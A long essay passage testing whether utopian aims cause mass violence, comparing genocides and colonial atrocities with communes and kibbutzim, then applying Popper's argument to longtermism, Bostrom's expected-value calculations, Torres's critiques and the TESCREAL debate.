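In Guatemala the army was fighting left-wing guerrillas and treated highland Maya villages as the guerrillas' base. In 1999 a truth commission reported that the whole war had killed more than 200,000 people and that 83 per cent of the victims it had fully identified were Maya. It also found that the state had committed acts of genocide between 1981 and 1983. Leader Maynard points out that the massacres drove many Maya to join the guerrillas. Officers concerned only with winning might have noticed this and changed course. General Efraín Ríos Montt, who took power in 1982, preached moral renewal on television, and the army put survivors in "model villages". But the army had begun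 the massacres under his predecessor, so the talk of renewal doesn't explain why they started.

In Rwanda, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, most of them Tutsi. The government was fighting a mainly Tutsi rebel army, and officials told Hutu that their Tutsi neighbours were its accomplices. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, who described fear, anger at President Habyarimana's assassination and pressure from other Hutu more often than a long-standing hatred of Tutsi. The economist Philip Verwimp sees a utopian element, because Habyarimana's government had idealised a nation of Hutu peasants. But it had done so since the 1970s, and the genocide began within hours of his death. The ideal may have influenced who was seen as belonging to the nation, but the war and the assassination explain the timing much better.

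Benjamin Valentino, whose *Final Solutions* appeared in 2004, puts more weight on leaders than on the societies they rule. In a passage that Leader Maynard quotes, he calls mass killing "an instrumental policy" that serves leaders' most important objectives and counters the threats they fear most. He argues that a small group with enough armed men can carry it out if the rest of the population stays passive. Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay studied the wars of 1945 to 2000 and found that governments were much more likely to kill civilians on a large scale when they faced strong guerrilla movements with wide civilian support.

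A leader's strategy can still serve a utopian aim. Valentino thinks the deadliest communist governments killed because they tried to take away people's property and way of life very quickly, and expected them to resist. On this account, their aim explains why they expected so much resistance. He adds that most communist governments never committed mass killing, which suggests that the speed and scale of the change mattered more than the doctrine.

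### Killing without a utopia

Leopold II ruled the Congo as his personal possession from 1885 to 1908. His agents earned commissions on rubber, and his soldiers took hostages, burned villages and cut off hands to make people collect it. There was no reliable census until later, so estimates of the population loss run from about one million to ten million or more, and they include people who died of disease. Leopold told European audiences that he was ending the slave trade and bringing civilisation, but his accounts show that the money went to him.

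No parliament could overrule Leopold in the Congo, and the Congolese had no way to remove him. He used that power for profit and caused enormous suffering. The abuses became harder to sustain after missionaries, the British consul Roger Casement and the campaigner E. D. Morel publicised them abroad, and Belgium took the colony from him in 1908. If Leopold had believed in an ideal society, critics of utopian projects would use the Congo as a standard example of total control. Althaus and colleagues add that colonial racism contributed, which is plausible, but contempt for the victims doesn't amount to a utopian plan to perfect them.

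The First World War killed around nine million soldiers and several million civilians. It was mass violence, but most of it falls outside Leader Maynard's definition of mass killing, which covers only campaigns that target civilians. No government went to war in 1914 to build an ideal society. H. G. Wells soon called it "the war that will end war", and in 1917 Woodrow Wilson promised to make the world safe for democracy. Such hopes arose after the war began, so they cannot have caused it, but they may have made a compromise peace more difficult.

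The First World War also helped bring utopian movements to power. The Bolsheviks took over a country that three years of fighting had exhausted, and Hitler probably would not have risen to power without Germany's defeat. Some of the correlation between utopian regimes and mass death may therefore exist because mass death makes people willing to support such regimes. Althaus and colleagues accept that instability and fanaticism feed each other.

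In Indonesia, the people with the utopian programme were the victims. The Indonesian Communist Party had about three million members in 1965. When a group of officers kidnapped and killed six generals that October, General Suharto's army blamed the party and spread a false story that communist women had mutilated the bodies. Soldiers and civilian militias then killed between 500,000 and a million people, most of them party members or supposed sympathisers who had no part in the plot. The United States encouraged the army, and its embassy supplied lists of party officials.

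The Indonesian army presented communists as treacherous and a deadly danger to the nation, which fits the pattern Leader Maynard describes. Someone could also call the killings fanatical in Althaus's sense, since many killers saw communists as evil and were willing to use any means against them. But the army was defending an existing order and its own power, and fear of the communists' utopia was enough to motivate the killings.

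### Cause, contribution and accompaniment

Mass killing does not require a utopian aim. Leopold wanted rubber, the Allies wanted to win a war, and Suharto wanted to eliminate the communists. A utopian aim doesn't guarantee killing on Cambodia's scale either, as the comparison with Vietnam and Laos showed.

A utopian aim can still be a contributing cause, and the best evidence is the choice of victims. A Soviet government content with private farms would have had no reason to deport peasants for owning too much. The same reasoning applies to the Khmer Rouge's permanent evacuation of the towns. Without the utopian aim, there would have been no reason for much of the violence in either case. The Great Terror is a less clear case, because a dictator with no vision of the future could also have feared traitors before a war.

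In other cases the ideal accompanies the killing but does not cause it. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* compares ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. His example is the Mongol conquests, which he attributes to the desire for an empire. A co-author replies that Genghis Khan may have believed heaven had given him a right to rule the world, and the reader answers that the early empire tolerated many religions. A conqueror who claims a mandate from heaven may well have conquered for the usual reasons, and Leopold's talk of civilisation is a clearer example of this. The comparison does not fit the killing of the kulaks well, because ideology directed that killing.

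How much a utopian aim adds to the risk is unknown. Neither Harff nor Althaus and colleagues measured it separately from hatred and exclusion. To test this properly, researchers would have to record the aims of many governments, including those that killed nobody, without knowing how each one turned out. The effect of autocracy is better documented so far. In Harff's study it raised the odds more than exclusionary ideology did, and in the Congo a regime with nearly unlimited power killed on a vast scale without pursuing any ideal.

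## Utopian projects that did not end in mass violence

Critics of utopia often cite the Jacobins, Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot, but seldom mention New Harmony, Indiana. The Welsh mill owner Robert Owen bought it in 1825 to show the world how to live without private property, and about 800 people moved there. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Utopian Communities*, they cut the marriage ceremony to a single sentence and raised children outside their parents' homes. They quarrelled about work and money, and the community collapsed within three years. Owen lost most of his fortune, and the other residents moved away or went back to ordinary farming.

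People remember massacres better than they remember failed communities, so a list of utopian projects drawn from memory will consist mostly of disasters and make utopian aims look deadlier than they are. But a simple count of projects can mislead in the other direction, because a low rate of disaster is not very reassuring when the worst cases are so bad. If a thousand communities closed without hurting anyone and one government killed 1.7 million people, the average would still be about 1,700 deaths per project. Identifying what Pol Pot's project had that Owen's lacked is more useful than counting.

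### How long communes last

Researchers have surveyed American communes several times, mostly to find out why some last. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century communities and called a community successful if it survived for 25 years. Nine did, all of them religious. Americans also founded about 40 communities based on the ideas of Charles Fourier, a French theorist who wanted to organise society into scientifically planned co-operatives. None of these lasted more than 18 years.

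*The Value of Community* (2017) points out that longevity is a doubtful measure of success. People may enjoy a commune for five years and then part as friends, or stay in a miserable one because they can't afford to leave. But survival figures at least include communes that failed quietly.

*Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier study of 143 communes that existed between 1776 and 1900, in which 63 per cent of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of the secular ones. The researchers then followed 454 modern communes, which had 18 members on average and ranged from vegetarians sharing a city loft to Christians living off the land. Between 1995 and 2000, 85 of them disbanded. One closed because its landlord sold the land, and a former member of another blamed poor leadership and the lack of any procedure for settling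 conflicts. Religious communes again survived more often, with 86 per cent lasting the period compared with 78 per cent of secular ones. But among the 233 communes with complete records, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for factors such as size, age and ownership of the land.

We can't use this sample to estimate how often communes turn violent, because it came from a directory that accepted only nonviolent groups that let their members leave. The historical samples are better for that purpose, although they leave out communities that broke up before anyone wrote about them.

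Strict rules seem to have helped nineteenth-century religious communes survive. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) compares the rituals and restrictions that 83 communes imposed on their members, such as bans on alcohol or on contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more of these requirements lasted longer, but secular communes with more of them did not. A possible explanation is that demanding rules drive away people who want to benefit from the group without working for it, and that members resent the rules less if they consider them sacred.

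*Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) describes how communities built commitment, for instance by asking members to give up outside relationships, invest their property in the group and submit to its authority. According to the Kirkus review of Kanter's later book, *Commitment and Community*, the most successful groups were "ideologically monolithic".

The communes that lasted are useful for testing the argument against utopian projects, although they often allowed their members little independence. The Shakers, for example, held property in common, banned sex, required members to confess their sins and separated children from their parents. They had a fixed ideal and strict discipline for more than two hundred years without killing anyone.

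### The kibbutzim

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, were a much larger experiment. Jewish settlers founded the first one, Degania, in 1910, and by the late 1980s about 125,000 people lived in about 270 kibbutzim. Members traditionally owned everything in common and received roughly equal shares whatever work they did. They ate in a communal dining hall and made major decisions by vote. In most kibbutzim, the children slept in a children's house. The founders hoped this upbringing would produce a new kind of person, which the Soviet government also hoped to create.

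Most kibbutzim have since abandoned much of this programme. Parents wanted their children at home at night, and by the late 1990s children were sleeping at home on every kibbutz. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, many kibbutzim began to pay members according to their work. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members had been more likely to leave, because they could earn more elsewhere. Their departure gave the remaining members evidence that equal pay was driving away people they needed, and a reason to change it.

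Kibbutz members could also separate when they disagreed about ideals. In the early 1950s, members of Ein Harod, one of the oldest kibbutzim, quarreled over Israeli politics and the Soviet Union. The quarrel divided families, and the members split Ein Harod into two kibbutzim, which still exist side by side.

The children had no such choice. A study published in 1994 found that 48 per cent of the infants who slept in children's houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of those who had similar daytime care but slept at home. The study covered only 48 infants, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it supports what many parents had been saying.

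The right to leave a kibbutz did not protect people who had never joined one. In November 1948 the Israeli army ordered the Palestinian Christians of Kafr Bir'im to leave their village and told them they could soon return. The army never let them return, and the next year settlers founded the kibbutz of Bar'am on some of their land. The kibbutz benefited from the expulsion, but the ideal of common ownership doesn't explain it, as it took place during a war over the country.

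### Harm inside small communities

Communities without state power have still done serious harm to their members. Oneida, for example, put pressure on girls and on couples who wanted children. Frances Wright, a Scottish reformer who opposed slavery, founded the community of Nashoba in Tennessee in 1825. She bought about thirty enslaved people, who were supposed to earn their freedom by working there. Unlike the white members, the enslaved workers couldn't leave, and overseers whipped some of them. When the community failed, Wright took the workers to Haiti and freed them.

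The worst case is Jonestown. Jim Jones, the leader of the Peoples Temple, moved about a thousand followers from the United States to a farm in Guyana, where he promised them a socialist society without racism. His staff took their passports, censored their letters and posted armed guards. In November 1978 the American congressman Leo Ryan visited, and several members asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen killed Ryan and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Jones then ordered his followers to drink poison, and 909 people died at the settlement, about a third of them children.

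### Reforms that sounded impossible

Defenders of utopia also point to reforms that once seemed hopeless. *The Untold Story of Utopian Communes In America* notes that some communes supported the abolition of slavery and the equality of men and women long before most Americans did. Defenders also commonly cite universal suffrage. In 1842 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons that it was incompatible with the very existence of civilisation. British men and women have voted on equal terms since 1928.

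In everyday speech "utopian" can just mean "impractical", and the abolition of slavery and universal suffrage are good evidence against dismissing an idea for that reason. They are weaker evidence against Popper's argument. Abolitionists attacked one specific evil and didn't need everyone to agree on a perfect society, though they differed from Popper's cautious engineer in wanting a change that nobody could reverse. Universal suffrage is even further from total control, since it gives more people the power to remove their rulers.

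Abolition was not always peaceful. An 1833 act of the British Parliament ended slavery in most of the empire, paying £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. In the United States, slavery ended through a civil war that killed perhaps 700,000 people. It would be odd to blame those deaths on the abolitionists' ideal, since the war began when southern states seceded to protect slavery, even though Abraham Lincoln had promised not to interfere with it where it already existed.

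Utopian thinking may still have helped these reforms. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison took some of his ideas about human perfection from John Humphrey Noyes, who later founded Oneida. Garrison never got the world without governments or armies that he hoped for, but he campaigned against American slavery and lived to see it end. His case shows that someone can hold a utopian hope and spend his life on a limited reform, though one case can't show that abolition needed the larger hope.

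### Utopia without a blueprint

The historian Russell Jacoby argues in *Picture Imperfect* (2005) that practical reforms depend on utopian dreaming. He also complains that critics stretch the word "utopian" to cover every dictator and terrorist. He says writers have imagined utopia as a place of peace, ease and plenty, from Ovid's golden age to L. Frank Baum's Land of Oz. The Nazis wanted war and racial purity, so he thinks they belong to a different tradition. He blames most modern violence on nationalism, ethnic hatred and religious division.

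Jacoby is probably right about the Nazis, but his test works less well for Cambodia. He quotes Baum's description of Oz as a country with no money, where neighbours freely give each person whatever he needs. The Khmer Rouge also abolished money and promised equality. Oz and Democratic Kampuchea differ mainly in what a government did to people to achieve the ideal, which a reader can't learn from a description of the ideal.

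Jacoby accepts part of the case against utopia. He divides utopians into "blueprint" writers, who plan the future down to the seating at supper, and "iconoclastic" ones, who long for a better society but refuse to describe it. He compares this refusal to the biblical ban on images of God. Detailed plans, he writes, often betray "more a will for domination than for freedom", because they tell free people how to live. He defends the iconoclasts, especially the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, whose *Spirit of Utopia* approaches the future through music and poetry.

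A vague ideal is not obviously safer, though. Marx declined to describe a future socialist society in detail, and the Bolsheviks took power with few detailed plans for a socialist economy. This left their leaders free to decide what socialism required and made it harder to prove that they had failed to deliver it. Bloch himself defended Stalin's show trials in 1937.

The sociologist Ruth Levitas gives utopia a more modest role. In *The Concept of Utopia* (1990), she argued that imagining an ideal society can console people, help them criticise their own, or move them to change it. She later proposed using utopia as a method. A critic identifies the picture of a good society behind an existing policy and asks what sort of people would flourish in it. She then sketches different institutions and invites others to find fault with them. Because users of the method expect to revise the sketch,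 it lacks the fixed end state on which Popper's argument depends. But the method does not stop a reader who gains power from treating the sketch as final.

Erik Olin Wright, another sociologist, looked for ideals that people could already test. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010) he asked whether a proposed institution was desirable, would work without bad side effects, and could realistically be achieved. One of his examples was the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where from 1989 residents met in open assemblies to help decide how the city spent its money. A newly elected mayor suspended the process in 2017. This disappointed its supporters, but the fact that he could do so also shows how far the process was from total control. Popper would have had little reason to object to such experiments, although Wright hoped that enough of them would eventually replace capitalism.

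### What imagining a better society does to people

Psychologists have tested Levitas's idea that utopias move people to act. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) assigned 201 Americans to fill in a questionnaire either straight away or after writing about their ideal society. Those who had written about a utopia were more willing to work for social change, for instance by volunteering or giving money, averaging 4.76 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.34 for the others. They were also less satisfied with their current society. In a further experiment with 197 people, the order of the task mattered. People who described their present society before their utopia were no more willing to act than people who had imagined no utopia.

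Whether a utopia motivates people also depends on its content. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine either an ecologically friendly city or a high-tech city of material abundance. In the first study, of 124 people, neither city made participants more eager for change on average. But the more they liked the green city, the more likely they were to give part of a one-dollar bonus to an environmental charity. There was no such link for the high-tech city. In a second study, of 288 people, participants thought ordinary citizens could do more to bring about the green city than the high-tech one, which may explain why the green city was more motivating.

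Both hopeful and frightening visions of the future may motivate people. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, ran two experiments with more than 400 people each. Imagining a world that had dealt with climate change made people more hopeful, and more hopeful people had stronger intentions to take part in climate action. In the second experiment, imagining a world that had failed to do so had a similar effect through fear.

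These experiments support Levitas, but the effects are modest and mostly concern what people say they will do. They are also poor evidence against Popper, because nobody asked the participants whether they would silence an opponent or break the law for the sake of their utopia. In the 2018 experiments, people who had imagined a utopia also judged their own society less fair. That judgment could lead someone to sign a petition or to lose patience with courts and elections.

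### Power, size and the freedom to leave

Popper's defenders can accept all the evidence about communes, because small voluntary groups never had the power that makes a utopian aim dangerous. This is a good reply, and it narrows the argument to projects that have such power. The Shakers combined a fixed ideal with strict discipline and harmed few people, so those two features aren't enough to cause mass violence.

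A weakness of this comparison is that communes may be peaceful partly because of who joins them. People willing to use force are more likely to join a revolutionary party than to start a commune to persuade others by example. The Anabaptist movement that took over Münster also produced the Hutterites, who began sharing their goods at about the same time. They never took over a town, but they also refused to carry weapons, so their peacefulness may owe as much to their beliefs as to their lack of power.

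The cases below differ in size, in who controlled armed force, and in whether people could leave or criticise the project. They are illustrations, not a random sample.

| Project | People | Could adults leave? | Who controlled armed force? | Open criticism? | Mass death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Harmony | about 800 | Yes | Outside government | Yes | No |
| Jonestown | about 1,000 | No | Jones | No | Yes |
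| Hutterite colonies today | about 50,000 | Yes, but without property | Outside governments | Little | No |
| Kibbutzim, late 1980s | about 125,000 | Yes | Israeli state | Yes | No |
| Kerala, 1957–59 | about 16 million | Yes | Elected state and national governments | Yes | No |
| Democratic Kampuchea | about 8 million | No | Party | No | Yes |

Size doesn't separate the harmless cases from the disasters, although a small group can only kill a small number of people. Jonestown was about as small as New Harmony. The Indian state of Kerala, far larger than either, elected a communist government in 1957, which began to redistribute land and reform the schools. Police shot several protesters dead during the unrest that followed, and the national government dismissed the communists from office in 1959. They have won and lost several elections there since.

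Tolerance of criticism doesn't fully distinguish nonviolent utopian projects from violent ones either. Hutterite colonies allow little religious dissent but are not violent. Tolerating criticism probably matters more in a state, as it did during the Great Leap Forward.

Freedom to leave and outside control of armed force fit the cases in the table better. Their effects are hard to separate, because a leader needs force to keep people in. East Germany is a partial test. Its communist government controlled the police from the start, but until 1961 its citizens could leave through West Berlin, and more than two and a half million people left the country. The government then built the Berlin Wall, and its guards shot people who tried to cross. It didn't go on to mass killing, so stopping people from leaving doesn't lead to that by itself.

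Leaving a community can help the people who stay as well as those who go. Kibbutz members learned from departures that something was wrong, and a leader whose followers can walk out has a reason to treat them better. Nozick's proposed framework of many communities also relies on the right to leave. But the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that leaving can also remove the critics who would have pressed for change.

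A legal right to leave is of little use to someone who has no money or nowhere to go. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that Hutterites expelled from their colony for changing their religion had no claim to a share of its property. For most of the 1930s the Nazi government pressed Jews to emigrate, but many could not find a country that would admit them. If a single project governed the whole world, even people with money and papers would have no other country to move to.

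## The argument applied to longtermism and AI developers

Nobody can move away from the risk of human extinction, and a technology that changed life everywhere would affect people who did not want it. Longtermists and the leaders of AI companies talk about stakes on this scale. Their critics argue that they repeat the reasoning of earlier utopian movements with much larger numbers.

### Bostrom's calculation

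The numbers come mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In a 2013 paper, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", he estimated how many people could live in the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. He started with Earth alone. If the planet stays habitable for a billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time, each for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or more than a million for every person alive today.

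Bostrom's larger estimate assumes that humanity spreads through space and runs human minds as computer simulations. It comes to 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". The calculation goes like this:

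1. One per cent of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ lives.
2. One billionth of one billionth is 10⁻¹⁸, and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction in risk is 10⁻²⁰.
3. Multiplying 10⁵⁰ by 10⁻²⁰ gives 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom wrote that the reduction in existential risk was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation asked about this in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and another confirmed that Bostrom's figure was ten billion times too low. The mistake doesn't affect his conclusion, since either figure vastly exceeds the eight billion people now alive. But the fact that such a large error makes no difference should make us suspicious of these calculations. Nothing would ever happen to reveal an error in the estimated value of the far future, in the way that a collapse would reveal an error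 this large in the design of a bridge.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made a similar calculation in 2021 with a much smaller population.

| Estimate | Future lives | Chance that the estimate is right | Reduction in risk | Expected gain, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill, a low figure | 10¹⁴ | assumed | 10⁻⁸ | 1 million |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10¹⁶ | assumed | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
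| Bostrom, simulated minds | 10⁵² | 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile Torres asks readers to imagine two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other reduces the risk of extinction by one hundred-millionth, with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake. According to the first row, the buttons are equally good, so someone who accepted it would have no reason to prefer either. With Bostrom's larger future population, the second button would be better even if the first saved everyone on Earth.

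### What the calculation assumes

Most of the lives counted in these sums are those of people who will never exist if humanity dies out. The calculation counts each person's never existing as a loss equal to the death of someone living. Many people reject this, because a person who never exists can't miss anything. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction saves less than a billionth of one life.

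The calculation also assumes that humanity will survive the centuries after this one. A model on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog instead assumes that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that this century is worth *v*, the next 2*v*, the one after that 3*v* and so on. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r*. Removing all of it is worth *v*/*r*, which is only five times the value of this century if the risk is 20 per cent. At that risk, if this century is worth ten billion lives, Bostrom's tiny reduction is worth about 0.0000000025 of a life, compared with 10³⁰ lives in his own calculation.

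The enormous figures therefore depend on the risk falling close to zero fairly soon and staying there. Some longtermists expect this, and a few expect AI to bring it about. Current Affairs quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, saying that if we get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable". The calculation most resembles the older utopias in requiring a permanently safe society, though not a perfect one.

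Finally, the person doing the calculation has to know that an act will reduce the risk. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is sympathetic to longtermism, illustrated the danger with a story. The head of the CIA tells the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. A millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is ten billion, so a president who trusted the arithmetic might order a nuclear attack that killed everyone in Germany, more than 80 million people.

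The president has left out the other effects of the attack. If it raised the risk of extinction by just one in 100,000, for example by starting a wider nuclear war, the expected loss would be 100 billion lives, ten times the gain. So the calculation, done properly, doesn't support the attack. But no government can measure risks this small, and the president could get either answer by changing a guess. Popper and Hayek found the same lack of knowledge in planners, but here no later result, such as a harvest, would show who was right.

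### Singer's warning and Torres's accusation

Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher whose work inspired much of the effective altruism movement, accepts that the future could be enormous. In "The Hinge of History", republished by Common Dreams (2021), he discusses the possibility that people alive today will decide whether intelligent life spreads through the galaxy. He warns that this way of thinking can make every problem except extinction seem almost insignificant, and can justify almost anything that improves our chances of surviving. He compares it to Marx's vision of communism, which Lenin and Stalin used to justify their crimes, and to the Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich".

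Singer says he isn't suggesting that anyone who now holds this view would condone atrocities, but he adds that Marx never imagined a government terrorising its people in his name. This is a fair warning about how later followers might use an idea, though not evidence that the idea would cause the crimes, since a ruler who wanted to crush his rivals for other reasons could also cite it.

Singer's remedy is to prefer ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people who are alive now or soon will be. Preventing pandemics meets this condition, but bombing Germany doesn't. Another advantage of the rule, which Singer doesn't mention, is that living beneficiaries can complain when a policy fails them. He also claims that reducing poverty and improving education are about as likely as anything else to help at a turning point in history. He offers no evidence for this, and someone working on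 defences against engineered viruses would probably disagree.

Torres, who spent years among longtermists before turning against them, went much further, writing in Current Affairs that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". In *Against longtermism*, Torres also calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, which draws on interviews with Torres and a longtermist, identifies the two main ingredients as a paradise to aim at and utilitarian reasoning about how to reach it. Torres fears that true believers could use the combination to justify violence, and cites Hitler and the Taiping Rebellion as precedents.

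When FARSIGHT asked for an example, Torres pointed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should agree to ban large AI training runs. He said they should be willing to bomb data centres that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. According to Torres, Yudkowsky reasons that a war that would leave perhaps three billion survivors, who might still create utopia, is better than an AI that would leave none. But Yudkowsky thought that advanced AI would probably kill everyone now alive. Saving those eight billion people is enough to support his conclusion, so someone who expected no utopia could agree with him.

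Torres also accuses longtermists of neglecting present suffering. For example, Bostrom called the two world wars "mere ripples" in the history of life, and Torres argues that longtermists treat climate change as a minor problem unless it threatens extinction. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, also argues that longtermism diverts attention from current misery, and adds that it has attracted money because it leaves the existing economic order alone.

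People can die from neglect, but the historical argument isn't about neglect. A foundation that funds AI research instead of mosquito nets has no power over the people who go without nets. The charge in *Radical Philosophy* is also hard to reconcile with Torres's main charge, since a doctrine that suits rich people because it leaves society as it is would be an unlikely basis for a revolution.

Torres's remarks about dissent are closer to Popper's argument. Torres says that three colleagues withdrew from joint work because longtermists had pressured them, and that other critics feared for their careers. If this is accurate, some longtermists treated criticism as an obstacle. Funding makes the problem worse, because a few wealthy donors pay for much of the research and young researchers may not want to offend them. But in 2022 effective altruists offered more than $100,000 in prizes for criticism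 of their movement. Torres also publishes in prominent magazines, an option Peng Dehuai did not have after he criticized the Great Leap Forward at Lushan.

### How longtermists reply

Defenders of longtermism say that Torres quotes selectively, and in two important cases they are right. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four". But Bostrom begins that sentence by limiting the claim to "standard utilitarians", and he doesn't count himself as one. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a global collapse as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom says that for moral and practical purposes we should perhaps regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad".

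Torres has replied that the criticism applies to the view these papers set out, whoever holds it. That's reasonable for the arithmetic, which gives the same result whether or not Bostrom believes in maximising expected value. But it's a poor reply if the aim is to predict what longtermists will do, because Bostrom has written about the absurd results of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values. Other longtermists have published papers on the same problem, which they call "fanaticism".

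The defenders also point out that many longtermists aren't utilitarians and believe that some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. *The Abusability Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, gives a different answer for utilitarians. It argues that they can use expected value to judge which acts are best without calculating it for every decision. People who try to work out whether a murder would be useful make so many mistakes, and have so many reasons to deceive themselves, that they will do better by following the ordinary rule against murder.

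Obeying a rule only because breaking it usually turns out badly works well in ordinary cases, but it may fail as a protection when someone thinks the stakes are enormous. He can always think that this case might be the exception. If he believes 10³⁰ lives are at stake, even a one-in-a-million chance of being right is worth 10²⁴ lives in expectation. A limit that doesn't depend on expected value is safer, since nobody can overcome it by assuming that more future lives are at stake.

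The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave large sums to longtermist projects, provides some evidence on this. FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and thought the usual utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing didn't work. Many people commit fraud without any theory about the far future, so we can't be sure that his philosophy led him to do it. But his reported reason for rejecting those rules is the weakness described above, and prominent longtermists had welcomed him and his money.

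Another reply distinguishes longtermism from one technological version of it. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to newer works, especially *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" only in 2017, years after the papers by Bostrom that Torres quotes most. Ord hopes that once humanity is safe it will spend a long period deciding what it wants, and many longtermists say they agree much more about what to prevent than about what to build. If so, they have no fixed end state, and the first step of the argument against utopian projects does not apply to them.

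Torres rejects this distinction and, in *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, accuses MacAskill too of "utopian visions", although MacAskill has proposed aiming for an intermediate state, "viatopia", that would leave the final destination open. Torres has a better case against Bostrom and Ord. Bostrom wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe, and Ord wrote that preserving humanity as it is forever might squander most of its potential. On these views, people who chose to live much as they do now for another 500 million years might be happy and free and still have suffered one of the worst things that could happen to humanity. Someone who believed that would have a reason to overrule their choice.

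Anders Sandberg, the longtermist whom FARSIGHT interviewed, replies that any ideology can turn harmful. He points out that religions have caused wars and that the search for social justice led to the Gulag, yet nobody concludes we should give up on justice. He adds that he has never met a longtermist who condones violence. If believing that the stakes are very high were enough to condemn a movement, we would also have to condemn the Allies' war against Hitler and campaigns against nuclear weapons.

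Sandberg is right that high stakes don't condemn a cause, but longtermism differs from most causes in that almost all its beneficiaries are in the distant future. People running a malaria campaign can count the cases each year and hear from those who still get the disease, but they could never hear from people a million years from now that a sacrifice made for them was useless. In this respect longtermism resembles the revolutionary movements that asked living people to suffer for their descendants, though those movements usually promised results within a generation or two.

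Longtermists currently have money and some influence on governments, but no armed force. Singer uses the example of Marx to argue that this can change. For that to happen, their doctrine would have to change, and someone would also have to gain control of a state and remove the people who could stop him.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024, Torres published a paper with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's research on AI ethics. The paper links the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, to seven related movements. Torres and Gebru call the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says the paper set out to explain how AGI became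 a dominant goal in AI.

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to British and American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres also point to eugenic ideas that survived into later work, such as a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures as an existential risk. By this he meant the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, although he thought genetic engineering would arrive before this mattered.

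Several founders of leading AI companies came to the subject through groups that discussed the singularity, the idea that AI will soon start to improve itself very quickly. But showing where an idea came from doesn't show what it will lead people to do now, which was also a problem with Gray's history of progress. Eugenics harmed people like Carrie Buck because officials could operate on them by force, and a chatbot company with a transhumanist founder doesn't have that power over its customers.

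Grouping the movements together also hides their disagreements. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* says the term is useful for outsiders who want to understand where these conversations come from, but objects that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Globaia, which summarises the paper for general readers, includes the same caution and adds that many people working on AI don't realise how close they are to these ideologies.

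People in the supposed bundle even disagree about whether to build AGI. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it, even by airstrikes on data centres. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to build it faster, and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) lists "existential risk" among its enemies. If the same ideology can lead to both positions, it doesn't explain much about why companies are building AGI.

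Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, a recommendation that doesn't depend on any of this history. They argue that engineers can say what such a system is for and test whether it does that safely. An engineer can check a program that reads X-rays against the diagnoses of good doctors, but has no comparable test for a machine meant to do everything. Popper preferred reforms with limited aims for much the same reason.

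### Are AI companies utopian projects?

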